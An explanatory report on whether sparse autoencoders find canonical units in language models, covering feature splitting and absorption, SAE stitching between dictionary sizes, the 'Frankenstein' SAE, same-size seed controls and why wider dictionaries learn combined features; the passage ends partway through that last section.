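# Do sparse autoencoders find canonical units? Dictionary stitching, meta-autoencoders and what can replace the search

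## Sparse autoencoders, dictionary size and what would make a unit canonical

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to work out, from the numbers inside a trained neural network, how the network arrives at its outputs. This requires units, which are parts small enough to understand one at a time that together account for the whole. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for such parts. It is a small second network that rebuilds the first network's internal activity as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. Since 2023, researchers have used SAEs to extract millions of readable entries from language models. Some of them hoped that a long enough list would be the one true inventory of what a model represents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues concluded in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (ICLR 2025) that no single list length gives such an inventory.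 The dispute continues, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues that basic features do exist.

### Why neurons failed as units

A language model turns each piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers called activations, and transforms that vector layer by layer. Many neurons, the individual positions in such a list, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This makes the neuron less suitable as a unit, though it is the obvious candidate. For example, in the one-layer language model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023), one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

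The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a language model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space (a particular mixture of neurons). In this report, a feature is a property of the input that the model itself represents. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more almost-perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. Any one text contains only a few of the features, so the overlaps between directions seldom cause much interference. But each neuron then takes part in many directions, so it seems to respond to a jumble of unrelated things when examined alone.

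Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition, even allowing only one neuron to fire at a time, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. They explain this with an example in which four equally common situations, A to D, each have a different correct next token, and the model has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron because it gives a lower loss.

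Neurons are still a useful baseline for SAEs. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) scored neurons and the entries of published SAEs on how well they rebuild the activations and how distinguishable distinct units remain from one another. Neurons rebuild the activations well almost by definition, since they are the activations, but they score badly on distinguishability. The published SAEs score better than neurons on distinguishability but rebuild the activations somewhat less well.

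### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes an activation vector **x** with *n* numbers in it. The encoder converts **x** into *m* new numbers, where *m* is usually much larger than *n*:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}})$$

The decoder then builds an approximation of **x** from them:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

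Training sets the matrix *W*, the offsets **b** and the vectors **d**. The function σ allows no negative values and leaves most of the *m* numbers at zero; the simplest choice, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Each of the *m* entries is a latent. It consists of the part of the encoder that switches it on and a decoder direction **d**ᵢ, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when it is on. The full list of decoder directions is the dictionary, and *m* is the dictionary's size, or width. (Much of the literature calls latents "features", which rather assumes the answer to the question of whether the two match.)

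Training minimises a loss with two main terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. Its average over many inputs is the mean squared error (MSE). The second term penalises descriptions that use many latents. In the earlier SAEs, *S* is the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' activations, and λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity. Without the second term, a wide SAE could copy the activations through using latents that need not mean anything.

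Later designs impose sparsity directly. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest latent activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest *k* × *b* activations across a batch of *b* inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. The usual measure of sparsity for any SAE is L0, the average number of latents active on an input.

Neither term of the loss measures meaning or how the language model uses the activation. An SAE can therefore do well on its loss and still find the wrong features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran SAEs on synthetic data with known true features, and the SAEs recovered 9% of those features.

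To compare latents from two dictionaries, researchers mostly use the cosine similarity of their decoder directions:

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}, \mathbf{e}) = \frac{\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{e}}{\|\mathbf{d}\|\,\|\mathbf{e}\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two decoder vectors equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It compares what two latents add to the reconstruction, not when they fire. However, Leask and colleagues compared two SAEs of different sizes and found that, for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5, decoder similarity was closely related to similarity of firing (R² = 0.87).

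### Dictionary size is a free choice

Nobody can read the right *m* off the language model. The researcher picks it before training starts. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same activations, taken from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards but cheap to study. They kept the training data and the sparsity penalty fixed and varied the width:

| Dictionary size | L0 | MSE |
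|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

From 3,072 latents upwards, the SAEs use about the same number of latents per input, between 42 and 44, but the error keeps falling because wider dictionaries offer latents that fit each input better. Each doubling reduces the error by less than the one before, though the error has no kink or floor to suggest that the dictionary holds everything and further entries are surplus.

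Sparsity is a second setting to choose, alongside dictionary size. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that an SAE mixes correlated features together if its L0 is too low and mixes them in other ways if its L0 is too high, and that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. The paper also offers a method for finding the correct L0, so there may be a right level of sparsity. It is much less clear whether there is a right dictionary size, because widening a dictionary does several different things at once.

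The first is feature splitting, in which several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent in a smaller one. Bricken and colleagues found the standard example in 2023. Their dictionary of 512 latents contained one latent for base64, a scheme for writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. Their dictionary of 4,096 had three, which together covered the same text. One tended to fire on letters and another on digits. The third fired on base64 that encodes ordinary ASCII characters, which they discovered by decoding the strings that activated it most strongly. With 16,384 latents, there were many more for base64. Splitting doesn't produce a strict tree, because latents can also merge as the dictionary grows.

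A larger dictionary can also contain latents for things that a smaller one missed. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. Chemical elements that come up often in the training text nearly always had their own latent, while rare elements had one only in the larger dictionaries or not at all. Roughly, a dictionary has an even chance of including a concept when the concept's frequency is near one over the number of working latents, so a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need about a billion working latents to have that chance.

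Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They took this as a sign that many more features remained to be found. The evidence for this is weak because, as they also point out, a model can pick out a specific thing by combining general features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together suffice for New York City. A dictionary with no latent for a particular borough may therefore still capture the information about it. Checking whether information is missing takes an experiment, such as moving latents from a large dictionary into a small one and measuring whether the reconstruction improves.

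Feature absorption is the third effect, and it causes the most trouble for anyone who relies on a latent's label. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that track a word's first letter in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One latent fires fairly reliably on words that start with S, but not on "short". Another latent, which fires on variants of "short", carries the S information instead. Its decoder direction includes a small component of the "starts with S" direction, and it fires about five times as strongly as the first latent, so it contributes roughly the same amount of S information. When Chanin and colleagues removed that component, switching off the "short" latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling answer.

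In absorption, a general latent stops firing on the cases that a more specific latent has taken over. Sparsity causes this: every "short" starts with S, so the SAE can activate one latent that carries both facts instead of two that carry one each. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy setting with four known features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared as soon as one of them occurred only in the presence of another. In real models, they found absorption in every SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. A person can still recognise the pieces left by splitting and add them back together, but after absorption the general latent looks like "starts with S" on all its strongest examples, and those examples don't reveal the cases where it fails to fire.

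### The hope for "true features"

The hope goes back to the 2023 paper. After seeing latents split, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of features which the method would return with an unlimited dictionary. Smaller dictionaries would summarise the same features more coarsely, so the choice of size would not matter much. They had some evidence that latents reflect more than the quirks of one training run. They trained SAEs on two language models that differed only in their random starting points, matched each latent in one to its closest counterpart in the other, and found a median correlation of 0.72 between their activations, against 0.46 for neurons.

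The same paper allows that some features may form continuous families, which no finite list of directions uniquely describes, and that in some versions of the theory the search for the "correct number of features" may not be a well-posed problem.

In February 2024, Demian Till's *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* proposed a different explanation for splitting. Bricken and colleagues had found hundreds of cases such as separate latents for "the" in mathematical prose and "the" in physics writing. Till suggested that the model might represent only the word, the mathematical context and the physics context, and that the SAE was using its extra latents to store common pairings because one active latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two. If so, a wider dictionary would move away from the true features. A month later, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) followed up this concern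 in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, which reported that SAEs trained on toy models did learn such combinations.

Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, made the broadest case against the hope in August 2024. Smith's post, *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes two claims that people often conflate. The weak claim is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions in its activation space, and Smith thinks the evidence for this is good. The strong claim is that all or nearly all features are directions. If the strong claim is true and each direction has one meaning that a person can grasp in isolation, then a large enough catalogue of features would describe the model completely. Smith was unsure how many researchers would defend this view if it were stated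 explicitly, but argued that a well-known safety proposal, to list every feature of a model and check whether each is safe, depends on it.

Several of Smith's arguments concern what counts as a simple concept, such as whether "dog" is simple or a compound of the breeds, and whether a network should have separate directions for "dog" and "greyhound" if both are simple. Other arguments concern things that a catalogue would leave out. A program may contain a variable that counts how often a loop has run. This variable has a clear function but corresponds to nothing in the input, so a reader would learn very little from a list of the texts on which it is active. Some knowledge may also have no explicit representation anywhere. For example, if a chess engine prefers one move because of a search 200 moves deep, the reasons for that preference may not be represented anywhere inside it.

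Smith also repeated a point from Leo Gao, then at OpenAI, that a wide enough SAE could assign one latent to each data point. Such an SAE would fit the data perfectly without explaining anything, so a wider dictionary's better score does not by itself show that it is closer to the truth.

These arguments are about what could be true, and Smith measured nothing, so the conclusion is limited. Smith considers SAEs useful for showing that a model represents a particular thing, but doesn't trust them to guarantee that nothing dangerous is missing from the list.

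### Unique, complete and atomic

Leask and colleagues turned the hope that sparse autoencoders find canonical units into a testable claim. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. They define each term in a phrase, and the full requirements are spelled out below.

A *unique* set of units has no alternatives, so researchers should find the same units, possibly in a different order, even if they change the random seed, the dictionary size or the sparsity setting.

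A *complete* set of units covers every feature the model represents. A low average error is only partial evidence of completeness, because missing a rare feature barely raises the average.

An *atomic* set contains no unit that divides into simpler ones. This requirement is the hardest to define, because "divides" can mean at least three things. Geometrically, a decoder direction may be a sum of a few other directions. Semantically, a concept may have parts that a person would name, as "greyhound" does regardless of how any model uses it. Causally, the language model may use the parts separately in its computation, which takes a causal experiment to establish.

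None of the three properties implies the others. Leask and colleagues use the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each coloured shape, can reconstruct every input, so it is complete, but none of its latents is atomic. If training produced the same nine latents every time, the set would also be unique, but still not atomic. Five of the six separate colour and shape latents would be atomic but incomplete. A set can also be complete and atomic without being unique. Any two perpendicular directions fully describe a plane, and neither is built from the other, but there are infinitely many such pairs and geometry alone gives no reason to choose one.

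Atomic is also easy to confuse with monosemantic, which means responding to one coherent concept. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a red triangle. A latent that fires only on red triangles is monosemantic, but it is also a compound of "red" and "triangle". Researchers usually judge a latent by collecting the texts on which it fires and asking a person or another language model whether they have something in common. The red-triangle latent would score perfectly on this test, so the many good interpretability scores in the SAE literature don't show whether latents are atomic. To test that, Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues had to decompose the latents themselves, which they did by training a second SAE on the first one's decoder directions.

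## Completeness: moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one

If a dictionary had an entry for every feature that a language model represents, a larger dictionary would add nothing. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask, July 2024) tested this by moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method called SAE stitching. Leask and colleagues later based their claim that small SAEs are incomplete on evidence from this method.

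### Inserting one latent

An SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent, so a researcher can add a term and leave the others alone. If the small SAE has *m* latents, the reconstruction after inserting one latent from the larger SAE is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}' = \underbrace{\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i}_{\text{small SAE's reconstruction } \hat{\mathbf{x}}} + \; g(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{e}$$

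Here **e** is the inserted latent's decoder direction and *g*(**x**) is its activation. The latent keeps its own encoder, so it has the same activation on every input as it did in the larger SAE. Its direction can also be used unchanged, because both SAEs learned to reconstruct the same activation vectors. The two SAEs have separate offsets **b**, but Leask and colleagues found that these were almost identical (a cosine similarity of at least 0.997) and that swapping them had a negligible effect on the error.

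The next step is to run the small SAE over some text with and without the extra latent. If the MSE falls, the latent probably carries information that the small SAE lacked. If the MSE rises, the small SAE probably had that information already, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

Most of the experiments use the eight GPT-2 Small SAEs described above, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They are ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, trained on 300 million tokens of web text. They take as input the residual stream at layer 8, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. To check whether the results held for other SAEs, Leask and colleagues repeated the procedure on two from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for its Gemma 2 models. These two have 16,384 and 32,768 latents and come from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Bussmann and Leask also report similar results for a pair trained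 on Pythia-410M, another small open model.

Testing latents one at a time is feasible, but testing every combination of them is not, so the method needs a cheap way to predict which latents overlap. For each latent in the larger SAE, Bussmann and Leask compute the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and every decoder direction in the smaller SAE, and keep the highest value:

$$s(\mathbf{e}) = \max_{j}\, \cos(\mathbf{e}, \mathbf{d}_j)$$

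For the GPT-2 SAEs, a latent that scores 0.7 or less is a novel latent, and one that scores higher is a reconstruction latent. Leask and colleagues set the threshold at 0.4 for the Gemma pair. The scores depend on which SAE is being scored. Scoring the 1,536-latent SAE against the 768-latent SAE gives 1,536 scores, and the reverse gives a separate set of 768.

Both of these SAEs have a latent that fires on the word "with", and the two directions are nearly identical (cosine similarity 0.99). The larger SAE also has a latent for the phrase "make sure", but no latent in the smaller SAE has a cosine similarity above 0.352 with it.

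### Which latents lower the error

Bussmann and Leask inserted each of the 1,536 latents separately into the 768-latent SAE and recorded whether the MSE went down or up:

| Latents from the 1,536-latent SAE | Lower the MSE | Raise the MSE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel (score of 0.7 or less) | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Reconstruction (score above 0.7) | 281 | 598 | 879 |

The rule is much more reliable for the latents it labels novel than for reconstruction latents, which it treats as duplicates. 96% of the novel latents lower the error, but only 68% of the reconstruction latents raise it. The other 281 reconstruction latents make up almost a third of all the latents that lower the error.

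It may seem odd that an extra latent can make a reconstruction worse. The small SAE cannot adjust to the newcomer, however, because its own latents go on firing as before. Suppose an activation contains 10 units of the "with" direction and the small SAE supplies 9 of them. The squared error along that direction is 1. A duplicate that supplies another 9 units brings the total to 18, and the squared error jumps to 64. More generally, if **r** is the part of the activation that the small SAE fails to rebuild and **e** has length 1, the insertion changes the squared error on an input by

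$$\|\mathbf{r} - g\,\mathbf{e}\|^2 - \|\mathbf{r}\|^2 = g^2 - 2g\,(\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{e})$$

This is negative only if **r** · **e** is greater than *g*/2, so inserting the latent helps when more than half of what it adds was missing.

The same algebra gives a reason for a threshold near 0.7. Suppose an input contains exactly *g***e**, and the small SAE has one relevant latent, whose direction has cosine similarity *c* with **e** and which fires at the strength that minimizes the error. The squared error before the insertion is *g*²(1 − *c*²). After the insertion, the new latent reconstructs the whole input, so the old latent's contribution is all error, and the squared error is *g*²*c*². The insertion therefore helps when *c*² is below ½, or when the cosine similarity is below 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. Bussmann and Leask chose 0.7 mostly by looking at where the effect on MSE changed sign. They also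 noted that it is close to 1/√2, but described that value only as the point where two vectors are more aligned than perpendicular.

In real SAEs, however, several latents in the small SAE may each cover part of **e**. If three mutually perpendicular latents each had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with **e**, they would together cover half of its squared length, and the break-even score would be 0.41. That might be why the Gemma pair needs a lower threshold, but Leask and colleagues chose 0.4 through exploratory analysis and do not explain why it works.

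### The "make sure" latent

The best worked example of a novel latent is the one for "make sure". Of its three nearest neighbours in the small SAE, one fires on "suggest", "note" and "report" (cosine similarity 0.352), one on "surely", "no doubt" and "probably" (0.301), and one on words about protection, security and privacy (0.299). All three are somewhat related to the phrase, but none means "make sure".

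For this latent, Bussmann and Leask compared the two complete SAEs without inserting anything. They split the inputs by whether the "make sure" latent was active in the larger SAE and measured both SAEs' errors on each part:

| SAE | MSE, latent inactive | MSE, latent active | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 latents | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |
| 768 latents | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |

Both SAEs do worse on the "make sure" inputs, so these inputs are somewhat harder in general, but the small SAE's performance drops twice as much. It trails the larger SAE by 0.478 on ordinary inputs and by 0.774 on these. The extra 0.296 is a reasonable estimate of how much worse it does because it lacks a "make sure" latent. Bussmann and Leask found a similar pattern on average across all 657 novel latents.

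The loss is only partial. The small SAE's error of 3.292 on these inputs is about a fifth above its usual level, so the SAE still reconstructs much of the activation, presumably with latents for the individual words and the surrounding context.

### How many latents are novel

For this pair of SAEs, 657 of 1,536 latents (43%) are novel. The introduction to Bussmann and Leask's post gives a lower figure of about 35%, with the other 65% of a larger SAE's latents resembling those of the smaller one. It doesn't name the pair of sizes, so the 35% presumably describes other pairs or an average over several. The two figures are compatible because the share depends on which dictionaries are compared and on the threshold.

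The percentage also depends on the definition of "novel". If it meant "lowers the MSE when inserted", this pair would have 909 novel latents, or 59%. These percentages don't measure how many of GPT-2's features the small SAE lacks, because a latent is not a feature and one missing feature may appear in several latents.

### Swapping groups of latents

Adding latents alone can't turn a small SAE into a larger one, because the reconstruction latents would duplicate information the small SAE already captures. They have to replace some of its latents. To find which ones, Leask and colleagues draw a bipartite graph, which links a small-SAE latent to a large-SAE latent only if their cosine similarity is above the threshold. Latents that are linked, directly or through others, form a group, and a swap replaces the group's small-SAE latents with its large-SAE latents.

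The simplest group is a pair such as the two "with" latents. Feature splitting gives groups with one small-SAE latent and several large-SAE latents. In a reply to a reader, one of the two authors mentions a weekday latent in the 768-latent SAE that splits into latents for individual days in the 49,152-latent SAE, and whose direction is close to the average of their directions. Some large-SAE latents are linked to two or more small-SAE latents, which suggests that they combine features that are separate in the small SAE.

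With both operations, it is possible to walk from one dictionary size to the next. Leask and colleagues did this in four stages, from 768 latents to 1,536, 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288. Each stage adds the novel latents one by one and then swaps the groups. For the first stage, the figures in the post and the paper give a fairly full picture:

| Point in the first stage | Latents | L0 | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
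| Small SAE | 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| After adding the novel latents | 1,425 | 53.1 | about 2.45 |
| After the swaps (the larger SAE) | 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |

Adding the 657 novel latents cuts the MSE by almost 10%, slightly more than half of the total improvement. It also raises L0 by about 18, because this step removes no latents. The swaps then reverse most of that increase, because the larger SAE represents the same information with fewer active latents per input.

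Both publications report that an individual swap generally raises the MSE, but the paper also reports that the swapping step lowers it on average during the walk. These findings are compatible, and the endpoints require the swaps to lower the MSE overall, from about 2.45 to 2.22. The likely reason is that novel latents can still overlap with the old ones, up to a cosine similarity of 0.7, so the hybrid overshoots in many directions once hundreds of them are in place. Replacing the old latents with ones that trained alongside the novel latents removes that excess. The original small SAE has no such excess, so an isolated swap into it lacks this benefit.

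A workshop version, *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, describes the error as decreasing monotonically along the walk. The ICLR paper makes the safer claim that each step lowers the error on average. The Gemma pair also allowed a smooth walk from 16,384 to 32,768 latents with the lower threshold.

### The "Frankenstein" SAE

Bussmann and Leask also built what they named Frankenstein's SAE by leaving out the swaps and collecting only novel latents from SAEs of many sizes. They started with the 768-latent SAE and went through the larger ones in order of size, adding every latent whose cosine similarity to each latent collected so far was below 0.7. They then retrained the decoder on 100 million tokens, because otherwise the overlaps add up and performance gets worse as latents from more sizes are added.

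The stitched SAE, with 40,214 latents, had a lower MSE than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. Its smaller dictionary didn't reduce the training required, because building it meant training all seven SAEs from 768 to 49,152 latents. Together these have 97,536 latents, almost as many as the large SAE.

The more serious problem is sparsity. The version with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 109.7, against about 44 for the ordinary 12,288-latent SAE. The encoders stay fixed and latents only accumulate, so L0 must be even higher with 40,214 latents. Bussmann and Leask acknowledge that an ordinary SAE with a weaker sparsity penalty would also reach a lower MSE at a higher L0. A commenter on the post made the general point that MSE and L0 should be judged together, as a trade-off curve, because a run with better MSE and worse L0 may lie on either side of it.

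Bussmann and Leask accepted that stitching was probably not a great way to improve the trade-off. But they argued that researchers want latents that people can interpret, and L0 is only a proxy for that. Each latent in the Frankenstein SAE fires on exactly the same inputs as it did in its original, sparser SAE, so it should be just as easy to interpret.

This is a fair defence of the individual latents, but it doesn't help much with the description as a whole. Someone who wants to know what the model represents at one word has to read more than a hundred active latents instead of 44, and many of them overlap. The retraining also changed some decoder directions substantially. Bussmann and Leask show two latents whose retrained directions have cosine similarities of only 0.73 and 0.74 with the originals, though they boost largely the same output words.

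Later work on pooled dictionaries suggests what happens when L0 can't grow. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) pooled latents from several TopK SAEs of the same size, trained with different random seeds. They removed near-duplicates with the same 0.7 rule, kept the 16,384 latents most likely to reappear in other runs, and retrained briefly. The resulting SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, but no better. This doesn't directly test the Frankenstein recipe, because the pooled SAEs were all the same size and the latents were selected for reproducibility. But it is consistent with the suspicion that much of the Frankenstein SAE's advantage came from its extra active latents.

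### From novel latents to incompleteness

Leask and colleagues infer from the novel latents that smaller SAEs are incomplete. This inference is plausible and has good support from the "make sure" comparison, but it also has several weak points.

Bussmann and Leask call their threshold of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary. They chose it after seeing how cosine similarity related to MSE, so the rule's success on this pair of SAEs is partly a result of that choice. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives an independent argument for a similar value. It used 0.7 to match latents between SAEs trained with different seeds, because this cut-off excludes over 99% of the latents whose encoder and decoder match different latents in the other SAE.

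Even so, a latent that scores just below 0.7 may not represent anything new. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) followed one latent across three seeds and found matches with cosine similarities of 0.65 and 0.79, yet the texts that activated it most strongly had the same pattern in all three. The stitching rule would count the 0.65 match as novel. A latent can also score low because it combines several things that the small SAE represents separately. For example, if the small SAE has three perpendicular directions for "large", "blue" and "square", a latent that combines them equally has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with each. Inserting it would raise the error, so some of the 29 novel latents that raise the error may be combinations like this.

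However, the argument for incompleteness doesn't depend on the threshold. Inserting a latent shows directly whether it lowers the MSE, and 909 of the 1,536 latents did. The threshold affects only how many of those are labeled "novel".

The 281 exceptions are latents that have a close match in the small SAE and still lower its error when added. Shrinkage may explain them. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) describes it as a side effect of the L1 penalty, which is meant to make latents fire less often but also makes them fire more weakly. If the small SAE supplies too little of a direction, adding a similar latent may bring the total closer to the correct amount.

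Adding an exact duplicate lowers the MSE only if both SAEs undershoot by more than a third. For a looser match, with a cosine similarity of 0.8, an undershoot of about 12% is enough in the one-neighbour case worked out above. Some of the 281 latents could therefore be correcting only for strength. Others may add new detail, such as a narrow latent that shares most of its direction with a broad one but also carries something specific. The published results don't separate these cases. Shrinkage can also exaggerate the benefit of some novel latents, so a fall in MSE is imperfect evidence that the smaller SAE was missing information.

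**Extra active latents.** The L0 objection to the Frankenstein SAE also applies to the basic insertion test. Adding the 657 novel latents lowers the MSE by almost 10%, but it also adds about 18 active latents to an average of 35. The ordinary 1,536-latent SAE lowers the MSE by 18% with only about four more active latents than the small SAE. So some of the benefit of insertion comes from using more latents per input. The "make sure" comparison is more convincing on this point because it uses two intact SAEs with similar L0 values (35.2 and 39.5).

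Inserting a latent adds both its encoder weights and its decoder direction, and the small SAE could have lacked either. Another commenter on Bussmann and Leask's post argued that finding the best sparse combination of directions is a hard problem, and that an SAE's single-layer encoder isn't powerful enough to solve it. If so, part of the small SAE's error comes from failing to activate the right latents, even when its dictionary contains them. One could test this by keeping the small dictionary fixed and using a slower method to search for the best few latents on each input. If the reconstruction of "make sure" were still poor, the dictionary would be at fault.

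The small SAE is missing "make sure" in the sense that it cannot express it accurately with about 35 latents. Incompleteness in this sense is relative to a level of sparsity. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions, so 768 independent directions could rebuild any of them exactly if the SAE were free to use all the directions at once, in positive and negative amounts.

### The same-size control

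Two SAEs may also differ because training starts from random weights. To check whether this explains the novel latents, Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of 3,072 latents that differed only in their seed, and found that 94% of the latents had a match above 0.7. The remaining 6% were unmatched, compared with 43% for the step from 768 to 1,536 latents, so most of the novelty in these SAEs comes from the larger size.

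The control does not carry over to other SAEs, though. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that earlier results above 90% came from fairly small ReLU SAEs. They trained two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order, and only 42% of the latents were shared. With about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were. Their definition of a shared latent is stricter, because the encoders must match as well as the decoders, but they also found that wider dictionaries overlap less and that TopK SAEs overlap less than ReLU ones. The 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues uses the decoder rule alone, with the same 0.7 threshold. In their main experiment, with 96 TopK SAEs of 16,384 latents on GPT-2, a latent had a match in another run about 75% of the time, so about a quarter of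 an SAE's latents would count as novel against another SAE of the same size.

These unmatched latents can be interpreted in two ways. The first is that every training run misses some features that another run happens to find, so a single dictionary would be incomplete even compared with others of its own size. Paulo and Belrose give supporting examples, such as a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, which has a good explanation score and no real counterpart under another seed. Across nine seeds, about 35% of latents appeared in only one SAE.

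On the other reading, the runs represent the same part of activation space using different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents which almost never reappear individually lie in a region that is much the same from run to run. They reproduced the effect in synthetic data with 100 known features, 20 of which shared a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly under every seed, but a latent for one of the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing, because many sets of directions describe a plane equally well. An unmatched latent of this kind represents something that the other SAE also represents, but in a different way. In real SAEs, masking such latents had little effect on reconstruction, even when Gerasimov and colleagues masked four times as many of them as stable latents.

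The novel latents in the stitching experiment don't look much like that, since almost all of them lowered the error when inserted and together they cut it by nearly 10%. But for wide TopK SAEs, a researcher would need to rerun the same-size control before attributing unmatched latents to dictionary size.

### Two models, and the question of a finite dictionary

The ICLR paper's evidence comes from two language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that both models are small and that they did not study very large SAEs like the ones Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, which could make the two Gemma dictionaries more alike than independently trained ones would be. This similarity would tend to hide novel latents rather than create them,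 so the finding that some exist probably holds, but the proportions and the 0.4 threshold may not apply elsewhere.

A larger dictionary may also lack some directions that a smaller one has, even when its reconstruction error is lower. In *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, many directions of the second SAE, trained on the 49,152-latent dictionary, closely matched a latent in the 3,072-latent SAE but none of the 49,152 latents in the larger one.

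Under a strict reading, a dictionary passes the test only if inserting any new latent would fail to lower its error. No finite dictionary with any error left can pass, because a new latent can always memorise one badly rebuilt input, as in Leo Gao's example of an SAE with one latent per data point. Failing the strict test therefore can't by itself show that a feature is missing. The evidence has to come from what the novel latents respond to. "Make sure" is a common English phrase, so a latent that responds to it is a much better candidate for a missing feature than one that responds to a quirk of one document.

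Judging roughly from the sizes of the Frankenstein SAE, the supply of novel latents shows no sign of running out as dictionaries grow from 1,536 to 49,152 latents. Of the latents in the 1,536-latent SAE, 43% were new to the collection. The share was 42% for the next three SAEs together and still 40% for the 24,576- and 49,152-latent SAEs, even though the collection by then held thousands more latents that a new one could resemble.

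This could mean that GPT-2 represents far more features than 49,152 latents can hold, or that wide SAEs keep splitting and recombining the same features into directions that fall below the 0.7 similarity threshold. The two explanations have opposite implications for whether to train a wider dictionary, and we can't distinguish them using cosine similarity.

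## Why a wider dictionary learns combinations and finer slices

A wider SAE can lower its loss without finding any feature that a narrower one missed, which is why a count of novel latents is hard to interpret. The sparsity penalty favours giving one latent to a combination of features that already have their own latents (composition). It also favours cutting a continuous feature, such as temperature, into narrower and narrower pieces.

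### What a combined latent saves

Composition reduces the number of latents that must be active at once. In an example from Leask and colleagues, each object has one of three colours and one of three shapes. With six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, representing an object takes two active latents, but with nine latents, one for each combination, it takes only one. Anthropic borrowed similar examples from a 1989 paper by Thorpe.

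The activation for a blue square is **b** + **s**, where **b** and **s** are perpendicular directions of length 1 for blue and square. SAE training usually holds decoder directions at length 1, because otherwise an SAE could reduce the penalty just by pairing long decoder vectors with small activations. The combined latent therefore has direction (**b** + **s**)/√2 and has to fire at √2 to reconstruct **b** + **s**.

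| Dictionary | Activations | L0 | L1 cost | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six separate latents | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Nine combined latents | √2 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the blue square perfectly, but the combined latent lowers the loss by 0.59λ. With *n* equal parts instead of two, the L1 penalty drops from *n* to √*n*. A TopK SAE has no L1 term, but a combined latent frees a slot that another latent can use to reduce the reconstruction error.

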